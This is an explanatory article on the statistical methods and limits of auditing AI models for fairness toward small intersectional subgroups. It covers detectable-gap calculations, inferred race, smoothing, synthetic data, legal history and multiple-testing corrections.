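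Suppose a hiring tool screens 200 older women. The employer hires the 40 whom the tool recommends, and 32 of them do well. The employer can't tell from its records how many of the 160 rejected women would also have done well. If 8 would have, the tool missed 8 of 40 capable applicants, a false negative rate of 20 percent. If 96 would have, it missed 96 of 128, or 75 percent.

Comparing only the people hired can even lead an auditor to the opposite of the correct conclusion. If the tool holds older women to a higher standard, those hired will tend to do better than other new employees, and the auditor might conclude that the tool works especially well for older women.

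An employer could get the missing data by hiring a random sample of the applicants whom the tool would reject, and a lender could do the same with loans. The employer would have to accept some bad hires, and the lender some unpaid debts. Both would also need a large sample to learn anything about a small subgroup. A hospital can get the data more cheaply when a definitive test exists, by giving that test to a random sample of the patients whom the model cleared.

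Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a model flags a patient as likely to return to the hospital and extra care prevents the return, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Even complete outcome data can be a poor measure of what matters, as cost was a poor measure of health needs.

### How small a gap can an audit detect?

Even with a known outcome for everyone, a small group gives an imprecise error rate. Suppose a model is wrong for 20 percent of people overall, and an auditor tests whether one subgroup's rate differs. The usual test allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The smallest gap that it has an 80 percent chance of detecting, known as 80 percent power, is roughly:

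smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ group size)

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power. For a group of 50:

2.8 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) = 0.158, or about 16 percentage points

The model would have to be wrong for about 36 percent of the group before the auditor could expect to notice. The smallest detectable gap is 3.5 points in a group of 1,000 people and 1.1 points in a group of 10,000. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people.

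Subgroups quickly become small as attributes are combined. In the next table, half of the people are women, a fifth are over 60, 12 percent are Black and a fifth have a disability. The shares are invented, and the attributes are unrelated to each other.

| Group | Members among 10,000 | Smallest detectable gap | Members among 1 million | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | 1.6 points | 500,000 | 0.2 points |
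| Women over 60 | 1,000 | 3.5 points | 100,000 | 0.4 points |
| Black women over 60 | 120 | 10 points | 12,000 | 1.0 point |
| Black women over 60 with a disability | 24 | 23 points | 2,400 | 2.3 points |

With 10,000 records, the auditor would probably miss it if the model were wrong twice as often for the last group as for everyone else, but the same gap would be obvious in a sample as large as Zink and Rose's.

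Spending varies much more than a yes-or-no error, which reduces the payment search's advantage. With the standard deviation of $30,000 assumed earlier, the smallest detectable shortfall for 2,400 people is about $1,700, still far below the largest Marketplace shortfalls.

Real records are less evenly spread across subgroups than the invented ones. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used test sets of 5,000 patients, drawn from the records of American hospitals that had treated people with diabetes. One test set had 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing patients by sex, four age bands and four categories of race or ethnicity made 32 subgroups. Eight of them had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

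The formula above understates the smallest gap an auditor can detect. It assumes the overall error rate is known exactly. If the auditor instead compares two groups of equal size, the smallest detectable gap is about 1.4 times as large. False negative rates are measured only on people who have the condition, so if a tenth of a 1,000-person group is ill, the auditor has data on only 100 relevant people and can detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Testing many groups increases the smallest detectable gap further.

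Many records can also come from relatively few people. Herlihy and colleagues reanalyzed 4,282 audio clips that earlier researchers had used to test speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Only 105 people had recorded them. An interaction between race and gender appeared when every clip was treated as independent. When Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's clips first, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the results. The interaction may still exist, but 105 speakers are too few to establish it.

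### Guessing missing attributes

An auditor can't form a subgroup from an attribute that nobody recorded. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6 percent of its American members, who answered a voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). People who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. After LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, its estimates showed the right direction of bias but not reliably the right size. For some uses, the law prevents companies from asking. American lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages.

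LinkedIn therefore estimates race from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two kinds of census figures. The first is how people with a given surname describe their race. The second is what share of each racial group lives in a given area. For a simplified case with two groups:

chance of being Black = (B × b) ÷ (B × b + W × w)

Here B and W are the shares of people with the surname who are Black and White, and b and w are the shares of all Black and all White Americans who live in the area. Suppose 40 percent of people with a surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and 0.02 percent of Black Americans and 0.01 percent of White Americans live in the area. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is then (0.4 × 0.02) ÷ (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 57 percent.

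An auditor can label this person Black, because that is the more likely of the two, or count the person as 0.57 of a Black member and 0.43 of a White member. LinkedIn uses the fractions, so it never assigns anyone a race.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the errors that labels introduce. They applied a version of the method that also considers first names to the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. It labeled 32 percent of Black voters as White, and 22 percent of the voters it labeled Black had described themselves as White.

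Xin and colleagues then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The table shows how much more Black voters would pay per month than White voters.

| How the gap was calculated | Gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Mixing of the groups through wrong labels, with no other source of error | $1.71 |
| Inferred race | $3.42 |

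Mislabeling some White voters as Black and some Black voters as White makes the two groups' average premiums more alike, which alone would reduce the measured gap by about a third. But the labels and the premiums both depend on addresses, and voters are more likely to be mislabeled in areas where the other group is the majority. Comparing the labeled groups therefore partly compares neighborhoods, and the final estimate of the gap was 29 percent too high.

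Even after adjustment for age, sex, and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race.

In other data, inferred race makes a gap look too small. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of applications for small-business loans on the online marketplace Lendio. The gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points when the researchers used fractions from surnames and addresses, and 2.3 points when they estimated race from images. Since the bias can make a gap look too large or too small, an auditor can't remove it with a standard correction.

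Combining attributes gives these errors more room to hide a harmed subgroup. Suppose a model is wrong for 40 percent of older Black women and 20 percent of other older women. If 74 percent of the older women labeled Black are in fact Black, as among all the North Carolina voters with that label, their measured error rate is:

0.74 × 40% + 0.26 × 20% = 35%

That result holds if the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's errors, but the premium data show that they may be related. Inferring a second attribute, such as sex from first names, would mix the groups further. Xin and colleagues expect the same kind of distortion whenever an auditor infers an attribute with systematic mistakes.

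Protecting privacy also makes audits harder. In LinkedIn's system, one team holds the estimates of race and another holds the results of the AI model. The teams exchange encrypted data, decrypt only the totals and delete the individual records afterward. Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn uses the system in production, so large companies can measure fairness this way. But LinkedIn requires legal approval, sets minimum group sizes and prohibits some measurements. Those rules suit a few planned comparisons better than a search through thousands of small subgroups.

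There can be good reasons for such limits. Zink and Rose warn that identifying marginalized groups can do harm when it means collecting or spreading stigmatizing information.

### Borrowing strength from similar groups

When the attributes are known but the groups are small, an auditor can use data on similar people, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients provide some evidence about the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data.

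Herlihy and colleagues do it with a regression that predicts each subgroup's result:

subgroup's result = base rate + a term for each attribute + terms for health and use of care + a term for this subgroup alone

They fit it with the lasso, which adds a penalty for every term that differs from zero. The regression returns each subgroup's raw result if there is no penalty, and the same result for every subgroup if the penalty is very large. They use cross-validation to pick a penalty in between.

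To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. They used nearly 74,000 other hospital admissions to calculate the true values of six performance measures, including accuracy and the false negative rate. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions from this group and checked how close the estimates from each set came to the true values. The regression estimates were much closer than the raw results, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. The regression's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20 percent narrower than the standard ones. Two older methods that pull every group's estimate toward a common average were similarly accurate.

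The gain in accuracy has limits. The regression detected no differences in the false negative rate, which Herlihy and colleagues attribute to small samples rather than equal treatment.

More basically, the method can also miss interactions, especially in small subgroups. The attribute terms describe additive effects, so only the subgroup's own term can represent an interaction. The lasso sets that term to zero unless the subgroup's result differs enough from what the other terms predict, and the required difference is inversely proportional to the subgroup's size.

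Suppose the penalty requires a difference of 1 point for a subgroup of 1,000. The next table shows what happens to an interaction of 40 points, the size of the one for older women in the earlier invented example, with the other terms held fixed.

| Subgroup size | Difference needed | Interaction in the raw result | Interaction after the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | 40 points | 39 points |
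| 100 | 10 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| 20 | 50 points | 40 points | 0 points |

In the smallest subgroup, smoothing removes the interaction, so the report shows only the additive effect. This is reasonable when most differences in tiny groups are noise, and it makes the estimates better on average. But an auditor searching for hidden harm is looking for the differences that are real, and smoothing is strongest in the smallest subgroups, where a single-attribute report is also weakest.

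Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing directly whether adding interactions improves the fit. In simulated results with a known structure, their test correctly detected an interaction between age and race. But it also detected one when the results depended only on the average number of diagnoses, so a positive test can be misleading.

### Synthetic test data

Another way to enlarge a small group is to generate artificial members. In *3S Testing*, a method that van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, introduced, an auditor:

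1. trains a generative model on the real test data, including the outcomes
2. asks it for many artificial people with the chosen attributes
3. runs the AI model on them and compares its predictions with the generated outcomes.

The generator adds no new information, so any improvement comes from patterns in the whole dataset that also hold in the small group. For example, if blood pressure predicts death in the same way for everyone, the generator can learn this from the majority and apply it to the small group.

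For subgroups defined by two attributes, the accuracy estimates had an average error of 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test data alone. These figures are apparently percentage points, in which case even the smaller error is larger than many of the gaps an auditor would want to find. The comparison also left out combinations with fewer than 100 samples, and van Breugel and colleagues caution that the method may fail when a group has only a handful.

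The generator has the same weakness as the regression. If its training data include only six older Hispanic women, most of the data it generates for that group will follow patterns from other patients. An interaction that makes the AI model fail for these women may never appear in the artificial data.

Synthetic data can also make auditors overconfident. An auditor could generate 10,000 artificial women from the six real ones and calculate a smallest detectable gap of 1.1 points, although the evidence still comes from six people and whatever they have in common with others. To account for this, Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators separately and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from the real test data and contained the true accuracy more often. Each additional generator requires more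 computing.

### Reporting what the audit could not detect

None of these remedies can make up for people missing from the data, so an audit report should state the smallest gap the audit could have detected. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit procedure for medical prediction models, reports this gap for each attribute, based on the number of sick patients in the smallest group. It also flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them.

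Roy and colleagues tested KAISEN on simulated patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases. They measured the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate (the share of sick patients whom the model identifies) or the false positive rate. The table gives averages over the diseases for some of the attributes.

| Attribute | Sick patients in smallest group | Largest gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
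|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 39 | 51 points | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 149 | 3 points | 15 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance together | 3 | 70 points | 102 points | Not tested |

If a report gave only the last column, the model would appear to have no age disparity. The other columns show that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, three times the gap it measured.

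The combination of race and insurance had the largest gap but is the weakest evidence. A gap can't exceed 100 points, so by this calculation the audit could not reliably have detected any gap. The combination has 14 groups, some of them tiny, so the difference between the best and worst would be large by chance even for a fair model. Roy and colleagues did not test this or two other combinations because they had not set a minimum group size for them in advance.

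KAISEN's detection limit is only a rough guide. The measured gaps for 12 of the 15 single attributes were below the limit, but seven of those gaps were still significant for every disease. This is probably because the limit is based only on sick patients in the smallest group, while the largest gap may involve bigger groups or healthy patients. The limit is therefore more useful for interpreting a negative result than for dismissing a positive one.

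The right minimum size depends on how common the result is. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how many members of a group a model must reject before the difference is statistically significant. If the model rejects 30 percent of people overall, it must reject at least 6 in a group of 10. If it rejects half of all people, it must reject at least 9. If it rejects 90 percent, as a selective employer's tool might, no group with fewer than 35 members can show a significant disadvantage, even if the model rejects every one of them. Simple arithmetic shows why. With the same 90 percent chance of rejection as everyone else, all 35 would be rejected 2.5 percent of the time:

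0.9³⁵ = 0.025

Above the minimum, detection improves gradually as the group grows. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap in about 9 percent of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95 percent when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing each subgroup's size, raw gap, confidence interval and smallest detectable gap, and labeling any gap the test can't confirm as "unresolved".

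If a result is unresolved, the organization can collect more data on the group, adopt a protection that doesn't depend on statistical proof, or merge the group with similar ones. Merging takes the least effort, but if the model fails only older Black women with disabilities, combining them with all other older women would dilute the failure again.

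## Which combinations of attributes should count as a group?

Zink and Rose chose their groups from the insurer's point of view. An insurer can discriminate only if it knows which groups lose it money and can use its network of doctors or its list of covered drugs to discourage them from enrolling. The loss must also be large enough to affect the insurer's revenue, and that depends on the group's size, the shortfall per person and how long the shortfall lasts. Zink and Rose therefore built their groups from common chronic conditions that need specialist care or drugs.

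They judged whether insurers could act on each condition but not whether insurers could act on each combination, and they list this as a limitation. An insurer that raises the charge for an asthma drug raises it for everyone who takes the drug, whether or not they also have heart disease.

### When nobody means to select

An AI model can harm a group even when nobody wants to avoid that group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple algorithm that the Dutch agency that pays student grants used from 2012 to 2023 to help check for improper claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. These seemingly neutral rules put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. The problem went unnoticed for more than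 ten years, while the algorithm scored over 350,000 students. In 2024, the responsible minister apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

The agency had no financial reason to avoid these students, so a test based on the insurer's motives would not have identified them. A better test for AI models is whether the error harms the group's members, persists in new data, and can be reduced, for example by retraining the model or having a person review its decisions.

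A group's size should matter less in an audit than it does to an insurer. If a model misses a disease in 50 of 100 patients in one group and 50 of 10,000 in another, it makes the same number of errors in both, but each patient in the smaller group faces a far higher risk of being missed.

An auditor still can't tell from that test which attributes to combine. The table shows four possible answers for a hypothetical audit of a lender's model.

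| Source of the groups | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legally protected attributes | Black women over 60 | Every applicant's race, sex and age |
| Any recorded attributes | Women who have paid a bill late | The lender's records |
| Clustering | Applicants with similar records whom the model often rejects | Records and decisions, but no demographic data |
| People affected by the model | Foreign workers who have paid late, because applicants suspect a problem | Applicants' time and records of the attributes they name |

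### Legally protected attributes

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) explains that the usual definition of intersectional fairness covers every combination of protected groups, such as white women over 60. An auditor who uses this definition can find harm to groups that discrimination law already covers, without having to defend the choice of attributes.

Even a short list of attributes can produce thousands of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

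2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592

Before adding age, *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations. The next table compares these examples with Zink and Rose's attributes. A full profile gives a value for every attribute, while a description such as "women with asthma" may leave some unspecified.

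| Attributes | Full profiles | Possible descriptions | Average people per profile in a population of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| European example | 2,592 | 14,040 | 386 |
| Criminal justice example | 2,520 | 4,704 | 397 |
| 12 conditions, sex and 5 age bands | 40,960 | 9,565,938 | 24 |

In practice, many combinations of attributes would describe nobody. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* argues that it is unclear where an auditor should stop adding attributes, but that considering only one at a time has too little moral justification.

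### The court cases on Black women

In 1976, an American judge raised the same worry about endless combinations in a case about layoffs at a General Motors plant in St. Louis. The appeal ruling, the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the facts. Before 1970, the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It kept women out of most assembly-line work, and none of the women who made seats and upholstery in its "cushion room" were Black. The plant hired 154 Black women for production jobs from 1970 to 1973. In January 1974, it laid off workers hired after May 1968, including every Black woman in production.

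Five of the women sued, arguing that the layoffs continued the effects of past discrimination against Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It dismissed the race claim so that the women could join another lawsuit. The judge wrote that allowing new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" could open Pandora's box.

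The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back to the lower court.

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), the essay that introduced the term "intersectionality", used the case to criticize what it called a single-axis framework. Crenshaw argued that courts based their idea of sex discrimination on white women's experiences and their idea of race discrimination on Black men's, so the law protected Black women only where their experiences matched those of one of these groups.

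Crenshaw also answered the fear of endless combinations. A white man who claims reverse discrimination is relying on a combination too, because white women don't suffer the race discrimination he alleges and Black men don't suffer the sex discrimination. Yet she knew of no court that had rejected a white man's claim for combining race and sex.

The Fifth Circuit had already accepted a combined claim in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions, and each job went to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The trial court found no race discrimination because a Black man had received the last promotion. It also found no sex discrimination, noting that women held 16 of the 36 supervisory jobs.

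The Fifth Circuit ruled that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women, so the employer's treatment of those two groups could not disprove Jefferies's claim. The court sent the question of whether she had suffered such discrimination back to the trial court. One of the three judges would have let the trial court consider first whether Black women were a separate protected class.

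### Does the harm have to exceed the sum of two harms?

Crenshaw describes several ways in which Black women can experience discrimination, although her statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism" sounds like a claim about interaction between the two. Sometimes the discrimination resembles what white women experience, and sometimes what Black men experience. It can also be "double-discrimination", the combined effect of race and sex discrimination, or it can be directed at Black women specifically and not be a sum of the two. She compares this to an accident at an intersection, where the cars may have come from one direction or several.

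Her argument therefore doesn't require the harm to exceed the additive effect. A statistical test with that requirement could also give the wrong answer. Suppose an employer selects 40 percent of white men, 20 percent of white women, 20 percent of Black men and 10 percent of Black women. Being a woman and being Black each lower the rate by 20 percentage points, so the additive effect predicts a rate of zero for Black women:

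40% − 20 points − 20 points = 0%

Suppose an employer selects 40% of white men, 20% of Black men, 20% of white women and 10% of Black women. Subtracting both the race gap and the sex gap from white men's rate gives a predicted rate of zero for Black women. Their actual rate is 10 points higher, a difference called the interaction, but the employer still selects them only a quarter as often as white men. If the auditor uses ratios instead, each attribute halves the rate and there is no interaction. An audit should therefore report the subgroup's whole gap, though the interaction is still useful for deciding what to repair.

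### Any recorded attributes

An audit that groups people only by protected attributes can miss a failure that depends on their circumstances. The reversal Avalere found in Medicare, for example, appeared only when race was combined with the number of recorded conditions. Similarly, a model that predicts reoffending might be accurate for young men overall but overestimate the risk for those with no prior offenses.

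*CIFA* (2026), an audit procedure for face-analysis models, tests demographic groups, then contextual groups, then combinations of the two. It ranks these groups by how much worse the model performs on each, tries to repair the model, and repeats the audit. This can expose a model that looks reliable overall but fails for, say, older women in poor light.

Context also makes gaps harder to interpret. If a lender's model approves fewer people who have paid bills late, the gap may reflect a real difference in credit risk. The auditor needs error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects, and lenders often lack the outcome data needed to calculate them.

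Auditors also have to divide numeric attributes into bands. They could compare people with no prior offenses to everyone else, or also separate people with one from those with two or more, and each choice creates different groups. Zink and Rose used only yes-or-no variables because allowing other kinds would have greatly increased the number of groups. Auditors cannot define groups by attributes that were not recorded, such as race in many lenders' files.

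### Clustering

Clustering sorts people by how similar their records are, so the auditor doesn't have to define the groups in advance. Holstege and colleagues tried it on data from the Dutch grant algorithm. Their method starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly does the following:

1. Find the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most, in this case whether the algorithm classified each student as high risk.
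2. Split that cluster into two sets of students with similar characteristics.

They used separate data to check whether the differences between clusters were larger than chance would produce.

The cluster with the most bias contained more students who were in vocational education, lived near their parents, and were aged 15–18 or 25–50. These traits matched the groups in which students with a non-European migration background were at a disadvantage, although the method had no data on migration background.

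But the description mostly repeats the algorithm's own rules, and an auditor would not have learned from it that ethnicity was involved. Finding that out required totals from the national statistics office on students' origins. Clustering can also miss a harmed group whose members have little in common in the records, because it scatters them across several clusters. Holstege and colleagues recommend clustering as a starting point for human experts when demographic data are unavailable.

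### Groups chosen with the people affected

People affected by a model's decisions may suspect problems that experts don't think to check for. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to assess a credit model trained on a standard German dataset of 1,000 people with 20 features. Experts who use this dataset usually check age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker.

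In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first said what fairness meant to them. They then chose features, divided them into groups and decided how large a gap they would accept. Software calculated the results immediately, and researchers wrote extra code for ideas it could not handle.

One participant combined foreign-worker status with a history of late payments and asked how often the model correctly classified creditworthy people in that group. This would show whether the model treated a late payment as decisive for foreign workers who were good borrowers, which checking foreign-worker status alone could miss.

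The approach depends on who takes part. Luo and colleagues recruited through a university's public postings and social media, and their participants' average age was 31. People also see mainly their own results. A Dutch student under investigation could not easily have known that the agency investigated students of other backgrounds less often. Participants can suggest groups to test, but auditors still need to search for the groups that nobody suspects.

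### What if the group is too small to test?

A legally recognized group can still be too small for its statistics to prove discrimination. Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which a Black woman had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. Promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought their share up to the expected level, and the court would not find discrimination based on so small a difference.

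AI auditors often exclude small groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) keeps only groups with at least 25 test records, and *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) considers only "active" subgroups, those whose samples are not too small. These rules prevent meaningless comparisons, but they leave the smallest minorities unexamined. The training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* similarly corrects gaps only when the statistical evidence is strong enough, so it may not correct a real gap in a small group.

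Himmelreich and colleagues propose a fairness measure with no minimum group size. They argue that a fairness measure should not set a lower standard for disadvantaged groups, should apply one idea of fairness consistently, and should not reward developers for collecting less data or making errors on purpose.

Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted score fails on the first point because it allows larger gaps for smaller groups. It can also discourage collecting more data on a group, because the group's unfairness score rises with its share of the data. If a model's accuracy for a group is 70 percentage points below average, increasing the group's share from 1 to 20 percent raises its score from 0.007 to 0.14, even if the model is no worse.

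Instead of requiring equal accuracy, Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether the model is accurate enough for every group. They calculate a range for each group:

accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ group size)

The "optimist" presumes the model is fair and looks at the top of the range, while the "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and looks at the bottom. Suppose the required accuracy is 80 percent and the model is right for 70 percent of a group.

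| Group size | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% to 87% | Passes | Fails |
| 2,000 | 68% to 72% | Fails | Fails |

The optimist's version lets the model pass because there is so little data on the smaller group, which gives a developer a reason not to collect more. In tests on 18 datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that both scores tended to rise as they added data on the group that determined the score. But they also trained the model on the added data, which could improve it. The optimist's score might still fall if a developer collected data only for the audit.

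The pessimist's version addresses the objection to minimum sizes more directly because it counts every group, however small. The model's overall score is the lowest value found in any group's range. The next table shows which groups determine that score in four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Group | Members | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Men in their 60s of "other" race | 10 | 69% |
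| COMPAS (reoffending) | Native American men aged 25–45 | 6 | 79% |
| German credit | Divorced or separated men aged 25 or under | 2 | 12% |
| NLSY (a survey of young Americans) | Hawaiian girls under 18 | 1 | −11% |

Accuracy can't be below zero, so the formula doesn't work for a group of one. It also fails when the model makes no errors in a group. The range then has no width, so a single correct prediction gives a score of 100 percent.

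An exact calculation avoids both problems but again requires a minimum group size, like the one Ferrara and colleagues calculated for proving a disadvantage. A model that is right 80 percent of the time has a 5.5 percent chance (0.8¹³) of being right about all 13 members of a group. With the usual 5 percent limit on false conclusions, a group of 13 or fewer is therefore too small to show that the model is at least 80 percent accurate, even if every prediction is correct.

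The pessimist's version still has an advantage over leaving the group out, because the report would record that nobody has shown the model to be good enough for these people. But an audit with thousands of tiny groups would fail almost every model and could not separate good models from bad ones. For the smallest groups, the organization would have to rely on other methods, such as examining individual cases and asking members about their experiences. Himmelreich and colleagues also leave open how to test many overlapping groups at once.

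### The harm of naming a group

Zink and Rose warn that identifying a group can stigmatize it. This applies to their own list of undercompensated groups, which includes people with mental health and substance use disorders. A regulator could use such a list to correct payments, but insurers could also use it to decide whom to avoid. Zink and Rose recommend that researchers write a social impact statement before using the method in a new setting.

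A report that a fraud model flags students from migrant families more often than other students could lead readers to associate those families with fraud, so its wording should make clear that the error is the model's.

Very small groups also raise a privacy problem. A published result for Hawaiian girls under 18 in the NLSY data would describe one person. An auditor can examine her case without publishing it as a separate row.

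## How can many groups be searched without false alarms?

Each group that an auditor adds to a search brings another chance of a false alarm. In an audit of language models, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested 738 combinations of two attributes. If a model treated all of those groups alike, ordinary tests at the 5 percent level would still produce about 37 false alarms:

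738 × 0.05 = 36.9

Much shorter lists also produce false alarms. An auditor who tested New York's 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity in this way would raise at least one false alarm about half the time, even if the tool were fair to everyone.

The auditor can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance that a whole set of tests produces at least one false alarm. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. If an audit flags 40 groups and 4 are false alarms, it has made the error that a family-wise limit is meant to make rare, but a method that averages this share of false alarms still meets a 10 percent limit on the false discovery rate.

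### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to limit the family-wise error rate is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 738 = 0.000068

The auditor flags a group only if its p-value is below 0.000068. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the model were fair to that group. This threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 738 groups to at most 5 percent.

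Himmelreich and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction as suitable for independent groups and say that overlapping groups need more care. The guarantee still holds when groups overlap, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But overlap makes the correction stricter than it needs to be. A chance run of bad results among Black women over 60 can raise a false alarm both for that group and for all women over 60, and the correction treats these as two separate risks.

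The cost is lower sensitivity. In the earlier formula for the smallest detectable gap, the correction replaces 1.96 with 3.98. For a model that is wrong for 20 percent of people and a group of 50:

(3.98 + 0.84) × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) = 0.273, or about 27 percentage points

Without the correction, the smallest detectable gap was 16 points. For a group of 1,000, the correction raises it from 3.5 to 6 points. To detect the same gap as without the correction, the auditor needs about three times as many people in the group.

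Adding still more groups costs surprisingly little. For all 9.6 million descriptions in the payment search, 3.98 becomes 5.84, and the smallest detectable gaps become 38 points for 50 people and 8.5 points for 1,000. The number of groups is therefore about 13,000 times as large, but the detectable gap grows by only 40 percent. Small groups are a much bigger obstacle than a long list. (The formula is only approximate for groups as small as 50.)

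### Comparing the worst group with the worst group in fair data

Permutation methods take overlap into account. To check whether any group fares worse than average, an auditor can:

1. shuffle the attributes among the people in the data, so that they no longer have any connection with the model's errors
2. calculate every group's gap and divide it by the gap's usual spread for a group of that size
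3. record the largest result
4. repeat this 2,000 times
5. flag a real group only if its result is larger than 95 percent of the recorded ones.

Only one shuffled dataset in 20 contains any group above that line, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the audit is about 5 percent. Without the division in step 2, nearly all the largest gaps would be in the smallest groups. In the audit by Rahul and colleagues, the largest group was more than 20 times the size of the smallest.

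The gain over Bonferroni depends on how much the groups overlap. If 738 overlapping groups behaved like 100 independent ones, the threshold would fall from 3.98 to about 3.48, and the smallest detectable gap in a group of 50 people would fall from 27 to 24 points.

The auditor also has to shuffle in a way that fits the question. Suppose a hiring model penalizes women and penalizes older applicants, but has no interaction, meaning no extra penalty for being both. Shuffling removes both penalties, so older women, who receive both, stand out against the shuffled data. This shows that they fare worse than average, but it is not evidence of an interaction.

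Rahul and colleagues were looking for interactions, so they built their comparison data differently. They fitted an additive model to the language models' ratings of invented people, kept its predictions, and randomly flipped the sign of each difference between the real rating and the prediction. If the additive model predicts 3.0 and the real rating is 3.4, the new rating is either 3.4 or 2.6. This keeps the additive effects but cancels any interaction. With the plain shuffle, a common auditing rule had raised false alarms in every simulated dataset without interactions.

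Flipping signs assumes that one person's leftover is unrelated to another's and equally likely to be positive or negative. Health spending doesn't meet the second assumption, because most people cost somewhat less than a formula predicts and a few cost far more. This skew has little effect in a group of 10,000, but it could make the method unreliable in a group of 100.

### Accepting a few false alarms

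An auditor who wants a list of groups to investigate can tolerate some mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. With 738 groups and a 10 percent limit, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank:

threshold = rank × 0.10 ÷ 738

The auditor finds the last p-value in the ranking that is below the threshold for its rank, then flags that group and every group ranked before it. At rank 40, the threshold is 0.0054, about 80 times Bonferroni's. If the group at rank 40 is the last one flagged, the smallest detectable gap is about 20 points for a group of 50 and 4.6 points for a group of 1,000.

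About 4 of the 40 flagged groups may be false alarms, and the procedure does not show which ones. It limits the average share of false alarms over many audits, so a particular list can have a higher share. The list is good enough for deciding where to look next, but it is weak support for a public claim that a model fails older Black women.

Overlap between groups is again a difficulty. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves the guarantee only for groups with no members in common, so it doesn't cover an audit of both women and older women. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, also prove it for overlapping groups when each person's result is yes or no, such as whether a diagnosis was wrong. The p-values of overlapping groups then tend to rise and fall together, and the procedure is known to work under this kind of dependence.

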